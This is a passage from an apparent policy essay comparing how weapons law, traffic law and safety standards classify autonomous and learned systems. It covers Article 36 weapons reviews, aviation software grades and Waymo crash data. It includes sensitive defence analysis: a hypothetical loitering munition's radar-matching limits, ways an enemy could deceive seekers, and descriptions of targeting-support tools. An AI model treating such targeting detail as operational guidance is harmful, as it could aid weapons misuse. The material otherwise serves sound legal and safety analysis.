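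Under the American definitions, the same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement on autonomous weapons, describes a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. If an operator identifies a tank and fires the missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank by itself, it is autonomous, even though its hardware and software are the same.

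This approach is compatible with the UN chair's view that a weapon's capability determines its class, because the two suit different duties. Officials approve a weapon before anyone knows how a commander will use it, so they have to consider everything it can do. The directive also relies on capability when it denies the exemption to any semi-autonomous weapon with an autonomous mode. A rule for commanders can depend on how they use the weapon in a particular attack. Paragraph 25 combines the two approaches, since its main sentence depends on what the weapon can do and its exclusion depends on what people have decided. As a result, it is unclear whether the tank-hunting missile is excluded from the class for one attack and included again for the next.

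The American definitions are also disputed within the United States. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they need only an update, at a time when the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons and there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Cars that drive themselves

Road vehicles have a civilian version of the same line. SAE J3016, the engineers' taxonomy that advises against the word "autonomous", sorts driving features into six levels by how the car and the driver share the work. At Level 0 the car at most warns the driver or intervenes briefly. It steers or controls its speed at Level 1 and does both at Level 2, but the driver must keep watching the road. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving under the conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 3 car still needs a person ready to take over on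 request, a Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a human could. The levels do not depend on whether engineers wrote the driving software or trained it.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses "automated" in its title and "autonomously" in its central test. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel this way safely and legally. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

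Legal responsibility shifts when an authorised system takes over the driving. While the system is driving, the person in charge of the car is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, and a company is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle remains fit to drive itself. The Act also restricts who may market a vehicle as self-driving, which should discourage the flexible labelling that Sharkey described among arms manufacturers.

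British traffic law and American weapons policy treat supervision in opposite ways. The directive classes a gun as autonomous even if a sailor watches it and can switch it off, but under the Act a car is not travelling autonomously if a driver is watching it, ready to step in immediately. Both choices are reasonable. The sailor may have only seconds to stop the gun, so supervision provides limited protection, while the Act keeps the driver of an assisted car fully responsible for it. But legislators who adopt "without a human" as their test still have to decide whether a supervised system meets it.

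### What it means to select a target

Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on the word "select", which has no authoritative definition. Sari shows that NATO forces select targets in many steps. Political leaders decide which kinds of target commanders may consider. Analysts find and describe candidates, others check the intelligence, and reviewers formally consider whether each candidate is a lawful military objective. Staff then rank those that pass. Just before an attack, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the one approved in the review.

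An autonomous weapon takes over only some of the last steps. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari compares two Israeli weapons. Before launching a Harpy, people decide that active enemy radars are lawful targets, store the radars' signatures, and set how close a match must be. The Harpy then searches for a signal, compares it with the stored signatures, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops emitting. The SPICE-250, made by Rafael, has a mode that learns before a strike what types of target look like, then compares them with what its seeker sees in flight. Sari finds the same basic division of labour between people and machine in both weapons, though the machine's share is larger in the SPICE-250.

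If "selecting" includes choosing the category of target, no current weapon selects entirely by itself, and any government could deny that its weapons are autonomous. If it means only finding and attacking an individual member of the category, both of these weapons do it alone. Sari would establish which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine, rather than argue over the verbs. The boundary would then fall at the choice of the specific target, roughly where the UN exclusion already puts it.

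He has a legal reason for this boundary. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their target is a military objective. They have to check the particular object, because even if rocket launchers are lawful targets, the object on the sensor might be an ice-cream van. If the weapon finds its target after launch, nobody can complete this check beforehand.

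Sari concludes that the machine must do some of the legally required verification, which conflicts with the ICRC's position that people must make all the legal determinations themselves. He argues that, taken literally, the ICRC's principle would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, although the ICRC proposes only to restrict most of them. The ICRC's proposed limits partly answer this objection. If a weapon can attack only warships, for ten minutes, over a stretch of sea that its user knows to be free of civilian vessels, little is left to verify after launch. The objection is much harder to answer when the weapon is used in a town. However, this dispute is about commanders' obligations when they use autonomous weapons, and both sides separate those weapons from others at nearly the same point.

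### People who approve in name only

A line based on what the machine does without a human gives armed forces and companies a reason to add a person who changes nothing. Sari sees this risk in the UN's list of verbs. If the class covers only weapons that identify, select and engage without a human, a token human contribution to any one of the three might take a weapon out of it. He wanted the group to drop "identify" and let "select" include it. The group kept all three verbs, but the chair's understanding of "capable" provides some protection, since a weapon that could do all three alone remains capable of it even when a person performs one of them.

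Decision-support systems are a larger gap. Israel's Habsora reportedly combines intelligence from several sources, for example to check whether a flagged telephone is at a given address, and suggests targets to analysts. Sari accepts that such systems differ from weapons because they do not apply force, but notes that automation may reduce a human decision to mere confirmation. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has pointed out that the UN's rolling text would not cover them. Conn et al. (2025) warn in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that such systems may nevertheless greatly increase civilian deaths.

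Drafters could treat nominal approval as no approval. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, an earlier UN draft did this by including weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation". The December 2025 text omits those words, which would have made the line harder to apply. An officer who approves 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, and whether that approval is nominal depends on what the officer can see, how often the system is wrong, and what happens to officers who refuse. Two assessors are much more likely to disagree about this than about whether an approval button exists.

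The capability test might help here too. Suppose a targeting tool sends coordinates to an armed drone, and an officer must press a key in between. If the tool and the drone could work just as well without the key, together they may form a system that "is capable of" attacking without human intervention. But Sari observes that, on this reading, sensors and computers that are not weapons might count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they can feed information into an attack. They might then need the legal review that states must carry out for new weapons. He is not sure that states intended this.

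Defenders of the line can also reply that other rules can cover what it misses. An officer who approves a strike must obey the law on attacks whether or not a computer suggested the target, and a government can write separate rules for decision-support tools. That is true, but it means accepting that a carefully designed weapon with no approval step may face stricter rules than a carelessly designed targeting system whose targets a tired officer approves.

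### Old guns and other machines that act alone

The opposite complaint is that the line covers too much, because any definition based on selecting and engaging targets puts the Phalanx in the same class as a drone that hunts individual people by their faces. The Phalanx is the ship's gun that British doctrine classed as merely automated. The US Navy developed it, it entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. It also checks automatically whether it has hit its target.

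Regulators can adopt the predominant "select and engage" definition without banning every weapon it covers. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) uses that definition and argues that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians cannot justify blanket prohibitions on existing or near-future autonomous weapons, and can only limit when and where armed forces may use them. The ICRC would restrict defensive guns and ban weapons aimed at people, and the Pentagon exempts supervised defensive guns from senior approval. The ICRC also notes that most current autonomous weapons fire at objects such as missiles and radars, in places without civilians, usually with a person watching.

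This answers the complaint about scope, but only by adding other criteria. The Phalanx acts without a human as fully as the drone does, so it gets lighter treatment because of what it shoots at and where, and because someone can stop it. The shared class also doesn't help an assessor decide what evidence to ask for. An engineer can test a mine's trigger with a set of weights, but can't use that method to test a missile whose seeker learned to recognise tanks.

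Outside weapons and driving, the line works only if lawmakers also decide which acts it covers. A spam filter deletes messages without asking anyone, and a robot vacuum cleaner steers itself around a living room. Weapons law and traffic law don't regulate such machines because each covers a single act, either applying force or driving on a road. Lawmakers writing a general AI law would have to decide which of the thousands of acts that machines now perform alone are consequential, and they could hardly do so without considering how much harm each might cause.

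## The case for setting assurance by the harm a failure could cause

Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer works out how the failure of each system would affect the aircraft and the people on board. The worse the effect, the more proof the regulator expects, so the computers that move the tail need far more than the seat-back screens. Regulators could treat every machine this way, imposing stricter duties where failure could do more harm. The technology inside the machine would affect only how its developer shows that it is safe.

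The approach is practical because engineers can often say what a failure would do without knowing how the software works. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. The software may be complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. The list would be the same if a trained neural network replaced the hand-written code.

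### How aviation grades its software

The FAA sorts failures into five classes by their effects. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has a design assurance level for each class. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives how many objectives developers must meet at Levels A to D.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
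|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | about 1 in a billion |
| **B** | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 69 | 18 | about 1 in 10 million |
| **C** | Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 62 | 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| **D** | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 26 | 2 | about 1 in 1,000 |
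| **E** | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | no limit |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires someone other than the author to check 12 more objectives. In Europe, too, applicants who use the standard should satisfy every objective for the level assigned to their software, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

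The probabilities in the last column apply to failures of the aircraft's systems, and engineers do not calculate them for the software alone. Engineers can measure how often bearings fail from wear, but a programming mistake is present from the first flight and causes trouble only in certain conditions. Testing alone could not demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it relies on a disciplined development process, whose rigour depends on "the severity of potential effects on the airplane".

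That figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faulty aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic ways to fail and gave each an equal share of the total, which comes to one in a billion flight hours. The limit therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely.

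### The same idea in factories and cars

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines industry's four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a safety function that acts only when needed may fail up to once in 10 demands, a thousand times as often as level 4 allows. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that ISO 26262 adapts this standard for road vehicles. The ISO 26262 levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order.

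Carmakers choose the level by judging how badly a fault could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how well the driver could keep control. Suppose a car's steering might lock at speed. If this could kill people, could happen on almost any journey, and would leave most drivers helpless, the steering needs level D. It needs only level C if at least 90% of drivers could still stop safely, and only level B if at least 99% could.

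The judgement about control depends partly on what a machine does without a human. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct a fault, so its maker cannot claim a lower level by arguing that a driver would cope. Fisher and colleagues point out that most existing standards barely address autonomy in this sense, if at all. A harm-based grade can still reflect autonomy, because removing the driver makes some failures more dangerous.

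### An argument from behaviour

Nolte and colleagues apply similar reasoning to automated driving. They respond to the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argued that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional process in which engineers divide requirements into parts, build the parts, and test first the parts and then the whole. In their view, an open road also breaks this process, whatever software the car uses.

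They treat opacity, sensitivity to small changes in input, and incomplete or wrongly labelled training data as problems specific to AI, but find many others common to trained and hand-written systems. Developers of either kind of system must decide what counts as safe behaviour and describe the conditions in which the car will operate. They must also allow for noisy sensors with a limited view, derive pass marks for individual components from a safety target for the whole car, and monitor the fleet for situations they did not foresee.

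A hypothetical case in the paper shows how developers could share most of the analysis. A car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The danger is that the car will continue in its lane too fast to stop. The safety goal is to avoid hitting people, but in their analysis the developers find that the specification does not mention hidden areas where someone might be standing. They must add these areas to the car's model of its surroundings and require the car to respond to people who may emerge from them.

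The goal and the seriousness of missing it are the same whether the developers write rules or train a network. Training a network adds a requirement for evidence, because the developers also need training data in which someone has labelled the hidden areas.

The case is only an illustration, and it leaves out the step where engineers would rate the risk. It also excludes continuing learning, which Nolte and colleagues treat as a separate category of problem. They admit that researchers still lack a settled way to derive a network's required test scores from a safety target for the whole car. Their argument supports a common starting point for both technologies, but it does not show that an assessor could reach equal confidence in them.

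### Rule-based systems that caused harm

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The software followed rules that engineers had written, but it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

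Classifying systems by the origin of their behaviour would have put MCAS in the less demanding class. Classifying them by harm should have put it in the most demanding class, but Boeing's assessment rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. If Boeing had rated it as catastrophic, the rule about single failures would have prohibited reliance on one sensor. The crashes are therefore strong evidence against trusting written rules, but they also show a weakness in grading by harm.

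US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radar missile, using criteria that people had programmed and that British investigators later found too broad. The soldiers operating the battery had about a minute to decide, and fired because they believed they were under attack. Neither the written rules nor the human decision to fire prevented the mistake. Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

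Software can also meet its requirements exactly and still contribute to an accident. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), a paper on the predecessor of the current aviation standard, cites the Lufthansa A320 that ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw in 1993. The software delayed some of the braking because the aircraft did not at first meet the programmed conditions for being on the ground. Comparing the code with its requirements would have revealed no error.

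The best-known death involving a self-driving car is harder to assign to one kind of software. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also delayed emergency braking by a second, a delay its engineers had intended to guard against false alarms. The human supervisor was looking at a phone. Trained networks presumably did some of the classifying, but people had chosen the delay and the rule for discarding her positions.

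### What accidents cannot show without exposure data

These accidents show that written rules are not enough to make a machine safe. They cannot show whether rule-based or learned systems are more dangerous, because that would require exposure data, such as miles driven, hours flown or aircraft tracked without harm. *Rise of the machines*, a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), warns that high-profile cases such as the Uber death may not be representative of highly automated cars.

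Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless taxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares the taxis with human drivers of the same types of vehicle on the same types of road in the same places. The taxis had significantly lower rates of crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag, or probably caused a serious injury. At intersections, their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles was 96% lower. None of the 11 types of crash studied was significantly more common among the taxis.

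The IIHS researchers independently reached a similar result. They examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways because the driverless taxis did not use them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

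Even this comparison needed a good deal of judgement. Companies had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all companies, 22% of the 736 crashes met or might have met that standard, including 64 involving driverless Waymo taxis.

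Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison over this distance. The federal data contained no fatal crashes of highly automated cars in those years, but American road traffic kills roughly one person per 80 million miles, so human drivers would also be expected to cause less than one death in 50 million miles. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that, according to Waymo's newer figures, its taxis had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had.

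Other American operators publish few or no mileage figures, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, partly avoids the problem by comparing types of crash. Among crashes of driverless cars from all operators, the share involving only one vehicle was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on which crashes were counted. But a low share may mean either that the cars avoid single-vehicle crashes unusually well or that they have unusually many crashes of other kinds, so Jang makes no claim about how often the cars crash.

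The Waymo results are good evidence that a system with learned components can do a dangerous job with relatively little harm, which weakens the assumption that learned behaviour is a sign of danger. But the comparison is with human drivers, some of them drunk or tired, and that is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in British law. There is also no comparison with a car that drives the same streets by written rules alone, so the results do not show how much the networks contributed relative to the hand-written code, the maps or the company's choice of roads.

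The grades used in aviation lack exposure data of their own. According to *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, there was no public evidence in 2014 of how many defects Level A software contained, or of whether the five levels differed in this respect. One analysis it cites found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. No passenger aircraft had by then been lost to a software failure, but this could be due to backup systems and pilots as much as to the grading. The link between extra objectives and extra safety is therefore unproven. That is a reason to doubt what the standard requires at each level, but not the principle of requiring more of flight controls than of a reading light.

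### Who rates the harm, and for what use

A severity rating depends on judgement, and the company that makes it has an interest in the result. Boeing's rating of MCAS relied on a mistaken assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Assessors can usually establish much more easily whether a component's parameters were set by training, so a rule based on that distinction has an advantage if regulators mainly want assessors to agree.

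Regulators can make ratings more reliable by requiring companies to write down their assumptions and letting others challenge them. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does so. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also check that pilots would recognise a warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. If pilots could not be expected to cope, the manufacturer has to change the system or the task. The ratings still depend on judgement, but written assumptions give an assessor a specific claim to test in a simulator.

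Another difficulty is that nobody can rate the consequences of failure without knowing what a machine is for. An error by an X-ray classifier might delay a diagnosis if the classifier only decides which scans a doctor reads first, but the same error could leave a cancer undetected if the hospital let the classifier discharge patients. Nolte and colleagues likewise begin with the roads, vehicles and people that a car will encounter. A regulator can grade each use separately and require a new assessment when the use changes. That works for aircraft parts and hospital software, but much less well for a model released with no defined use.

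The regulator must also decide which harms count. Many technical standards consider only physical injury, though Nolte and colleagues note that broader definitions exist. They mention a car that obstructs emergency responders, which may hurt nobody directly. A credit-scoring program can wrongly deny credit to thousands of people without injuring any of them. Almost any weapon, by contrast, could kill if it malfunctioned, so a scale based on the number of deaths might put a simple mine and a drone that hunts people in the same top class.

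### When technology affects more than the evidence

Even standards that set assurance by harm sometimes single out particular technologies. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of an industrial safety standard, a table of design techniques includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard recommends against this technique at safety integrity levels 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation either way at level 1. At first sight, this contradicts the principle that technology should affect only how developers show that a system is safe.

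The entry covers only AI that helps a system deal with its own faults, not, for example, a network that recognises people near a machine. The table gives the same ratings to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system reassigns its tasks to other hardware after a fault, even when people wrote all the rules for doing so. This suggests that the committee was more worried about systems that alter themselves in use than about learned behaviour as such. A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended" if they give reasons and the assessor agrees.

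ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle standard, fits the harm-based view better. It applies only to AI, but the special work on data and models comes after engineers have analysed the dangers of the whole vehicle and set its safety requirements.

A standard can still exclude a technology without naming it. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that trained software can meet the objectives for Level D, despite major conflicts with traditional development methods. Level A has almost three times as many objectives, and if no trained network can meet them, the technology in effect determines which jobs a system may do. Supporters of a harm-based line can accept this exclusion where failure would kill people and nobody has adequate evidence of safety. They would have to object if the developer had equally good evidence of a kind the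 standard did not recognize.

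## How weapons legal reviews treat learned behaviour

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances", but does not prescribe a method or any particular kind of evidence. The duty covers all new weapons. It applies to a missile whether engineers wrote its targeting rules or trained a network to replace them, and whether or not a person approves each shot. Learned behaviour can therefore affect the legal tests or the evidence in a review, but not whether the state has to carry one out.

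### Who reviews weapons, and what outsiders can know

More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel, which are not parties, also review new weapons. The US does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law, which would bind states that never joined the protocol. Israel told a 2016 meeting on autonomous weapons that reviews are the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but did not call them a legal duty.

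Buchan thinks every state must review a weapon before fielding it, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to ensure respect for the law of war. That duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, which begins when a state first studies a weapon and covers every rule of international law that binds that state.

States usually keep their reviews secret for national security reasons, so more states may conduct them than have been counted. Outsiders cannot tell how rigorous the reviews are or whether a reviewer has ever rejected a weapon because nobody could explain its behaviour. Public knowledge of how reviews treat learned behaviour comes mostly from guidance and scholarship, and very little comes from actual decisions.

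Article 36 does not require a standing committee, so an official may review a weapon alone, and even a commander in the field may do it with help from a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a field review would work for complex AI, because the reviewer has to understand how developers trained the system and what the test results mean, possibly without engineers to ask. A state that buys a weapon must also carry out its own review, whatever the manufacturer or another government has concluded. Reviewing a learned system may be hard if the seller withholds the training data.

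### What counts as a weapon, means or method

Reviewers first decide whether an item needs a review. A weapon, in the usual legal sense, is an instrument for committing acts of violence against an enemy. States also review the parts integral to it, so the Netherlands and Switzerland would examine a missile's targeting sensor together with the missile. Buchan treats all of Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain of steps runs from identifying an incoming rocket to intercepting it. A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons, such as attacking with swarms of drones.

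A means of warfare is equipment, other than weapons, that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan argues that this includes decision-support systems that inform targeting, and gives three Israeli examples. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. People still make the final decision to attack, but the systems help determine which people and structures are considered as targets. Software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate would not need a review.

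On this reading, Article 36 covers the targeting tools that most definitions of autonomous weapons leave out. But practice differs between states. The US reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it would review a targeting tool only if it were an integral part of a weapon.

### The legal tests and the possible results

Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force describes the usual review method in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Reviewers check whether international law specifically prohibits or restricts the weapon, as it does chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They then apply the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A state may add its own policy limits. Throughout, reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

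Weapons legal reviews do not normally cover the rules for individual attacks, such as the ban on attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians. Commanders apply those rules because they know the circumstances of each attack. This division of labour no longer works well when software selects the target.

Copeland therefore proposes an additional "functional review" of software that performs targeting tasks. Reviewers identify the legal rule that governs each task and the standard the software must meet. They then test the software in realistic scenarios that vary in terrain, weather and tactical situation, and decide how much human control the weapon needs.

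The reviewer can approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, or reject it. Buchan illustrates conditional approval with an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects targets by pre-programmed criteria. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to situations in which it works. The vehicle's behaviour is rule-based, so conditional approval is not limited to systems that learn.

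Some serious legal problems arise whether a system's behaviour was learned or programmed. Where's Daddy? is meant to help forces strike people at home, so Buchan argues that a review must warn commanders of the risk of excessive harm to civilians and require a careful assessment before each attack. The warning would be just as necessary if people had written every rule in the system.

### Four difficulties with AI

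Buchan identifies four reasons why AI is hard to review, even for lawyers who work closely with engineers:

- **Opacity.** A network may distinguish combatants from civilians very well in tests, but if nobody can explain why, its success may be "more luck than judgement".
- **Unrepresentative data.** Developers may train a system on incomplete, artificial or biased data, so it may behave unpredictably in surroundings it has not met before.
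- **Emergent behaviour.** A system that keeps learning may start to do things that its makers never tested.
- **Adversarial attack.** An enemy may hack the system, or change the appearance of a school bus so that the system takes it for a military transport.

Not all of these problems affect every learned system, and some also affect systems that follow written rules. Emergent behaviour, as Buchan describes it, requires continued learning, so a frozen model does not have it. Hackers can alter hand-written software too, and a decoy transmitter can fool a missile that follows a written rule about radar signals.

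Unrepresentative data is roughly equivalent to the overly broad criteria that led a Patriot battery to attack a British Tornado. Investigators could find that fault by reading the criteria, but they could not have found a similar fault by reading a network's parameters.

Buchan says technical experts must satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, reviewers may limit the system to defensive purposes or to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control whenever it is deployed. If these restrictions are impossible or inadequate, reviewers may have to reject the system.

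Limiting a weapon to a stable environment is the most direct remedy for unrepresentative data, because the weapon then operates only in situations like those in which it was tested. The other two conditions, defensive use and human control, offer less protection by themselves, since the Patriot that shot down the Tornado met both.

### Whether opacity makes a weapon indiscriminate

The ICRC argues that some opaque weapons are already unlawful, whatever conditions a reviewer might attach. Customary law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. If the way an autonomous weapon works prevents its user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, the user cannot direct it at such an objective. Using it would be "tantamount to blind firing", so the ICRC considers it indiscriminate by nature.

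The step from "opaque" to "cannot be directed" is weak, because a person may be able to predict what a machine will do without being able to explain it. The UK Ministry of Defence relies on this difference in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936. It accepts that explaining an individual decision by a learned system may be difficult or impossible, but adds that "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Testing can show the overall level of risk even if nobody can explain any single output.

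JSP 936 requires more than good test scores. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and limit its behaviour, for example by restricting where it works, for how long or on what tasks. They must then demonstrate its performance in those conditions, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the remaining uncertainty presents too much risk, the armed forces must not use AI.

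The use of artillery supports the British view. A gunner cannot say exactly where the next shell will land, but knows from trials how widely shells scatter around the point of aim. That knowledge is enough to use the gun lawfully against a depot in open country, though perhaps not against one beside a school. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms whose behaviour is known only as a set of probabilities, but the effects of many ordinary weapons are also known only as probabilities.

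The ICRC's position is stronger than the comparison with shells suggests, because a shell's errors cluster around the aim point, while an autonomous weapon may pick the wrong object anywhere in its search area. Test results also apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and when a system is opaque, it is harder to know which differences from those conditions matter.

Suppose every missile launcher in the training and test pictures stood on bare earth, and the network learned to look for bare earth. It would score very well in the trial but fail to recognise a launcher in a car park. An explanation of how the network worked would reveal the flaw, but more tests with similar pictures would not.

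An opaque weapon is therefore indiscriminate if nobody can establish the conditions in which its test results stop applying. That uncertainty is most likely with weapons whose functioning can change after an attack begins, which particularly concern the ICRC. The argument is much weaker for a frozen model that engineers have tested thoroughly in the few conditions where forces will use it.

The ICRC's proposed treaty would ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Taken literally, this requires all three, so a weapon with an excellent test record but no explanation for its effects would be banned, although the word "sufficiently" allows some flexibility. In a separate proposal on how forces use these weapons, the ICRC bases the standard on whether a user can be reasonably satisfied that an attack will not be indiscriminate. Good evidence from a narrow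 setting might meet that standard.

### One munition with two seekers

A hypothetical loitering munition circles over an area for up to an hour and dives on the first object that matches its target profile, without anyone approving the individual strike. The first version attacks air-defence radars, following a written rule to strike any transmitter that operates between 3.0 and 3.1 gigahertz and sends 900 to 1,100 pulses a second. In the second version, the manufacturer keeps the airframe, warhead and controls but replaces the radar seeker with a camera and a frozen neural network trained to recognise mobile missile launchers.

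Much of the legal review is the same for both versions. No treaty specifically bans either one, and the warhead injures people in the same way, so reviewers reach the same conclusion about unnecessary suffering. They must also ask whether operators can restrict the search area and call off an attack. Neither seeker can tell whether there is a hospital beside the target, so both versions need limits on where forces may use them.

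The evidence about the seeker is different.

| Reviewer's question | Written radar rule | Frozen image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **What will trigger an attack?** | The stored limits, which anyone can read | Results from labelled pictures, since nobody can list every image that would match |
| **Which civilian objects might match?** | A comparison with the signals of known civilian radars | Trials with similar-looking vehicles, such as fuel tankers and mobile cranes |
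| **Does the software meet its requirements?** | Inspection of the code, and tests with signals at the edges of the limits | Records of the training data and method, and tests with independently collected pictures |
| **What could make the evidence out of date?** | New military or civilian transmitters | New vehicles, backgrounds, weather or cameras |
| **How might an enemy deceive it?** | Decoy transmitters | Paint, netting or dummy launchers |

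A reviewer who compared the radar rule with a list of civilian radars would soon see that the munition could attack civilian ships near a busy port, even though the rule is readable. Many merchant ships carry navigation radars that transmit at about 3.05 gigahertz, and some may send pulses at a rate that matches the rule. The reviewer could require narrower limits or forbid the munition's use near the sea.

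The classifier has no such rule to compare with a list. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that, with machine learning, developers often cannot trace requirements through to the code. They must instead show that the training algorithm and its data requirements together meet the intent of the broader software requirements. They must also keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and show that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside its intended conditions.

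Suppose the independent trial uses pictures of 1,000 launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries. The network recognises 950 of the launchers and mistakes 10 of the lorries for launchers. If the munition then searches a valley containing two launchers and 400 civilian lorries, and makes mistakes at the same rate, it will on average match about two launchers and four lorries, so about two-thirds of the matches would be civilian. In a closed military area with two launchers and only five civilian lorries, about one match in 40 would be a lorry.

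A reviewer might approve the munition for the closed area but not for the valley, although the network is identical. The trial does not settle whether a rate of one in 40 is acceptable, because that is a legal judgement and Article 36 sets no numerical limit.

Detailed results could justify further conditions. If all ten mistakes involved lorries photographed at dusk, the reviewer could forbid attacks at dusk. But if the trial included no fire engines, the reviewer would have no good basis for predicting how the network would treat one. With the radar rule, the reviewer knows exactly which signals will match and has to find out which civilian objects send them, whereas with the classifier the reviewer must also discover by experiment what will match.

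### Australian and British practice

Australia revised its guide to legal reviews in 2024. The first part covers definitions and responsibilities, and the second covers the traditional legal tests. According to Copeland, a new third part adds the functional review for new and emerging technology, including autonomous weapons. He wrote in March 2024 that the armed forces planned to try out this step over the next 12 to 24 months.

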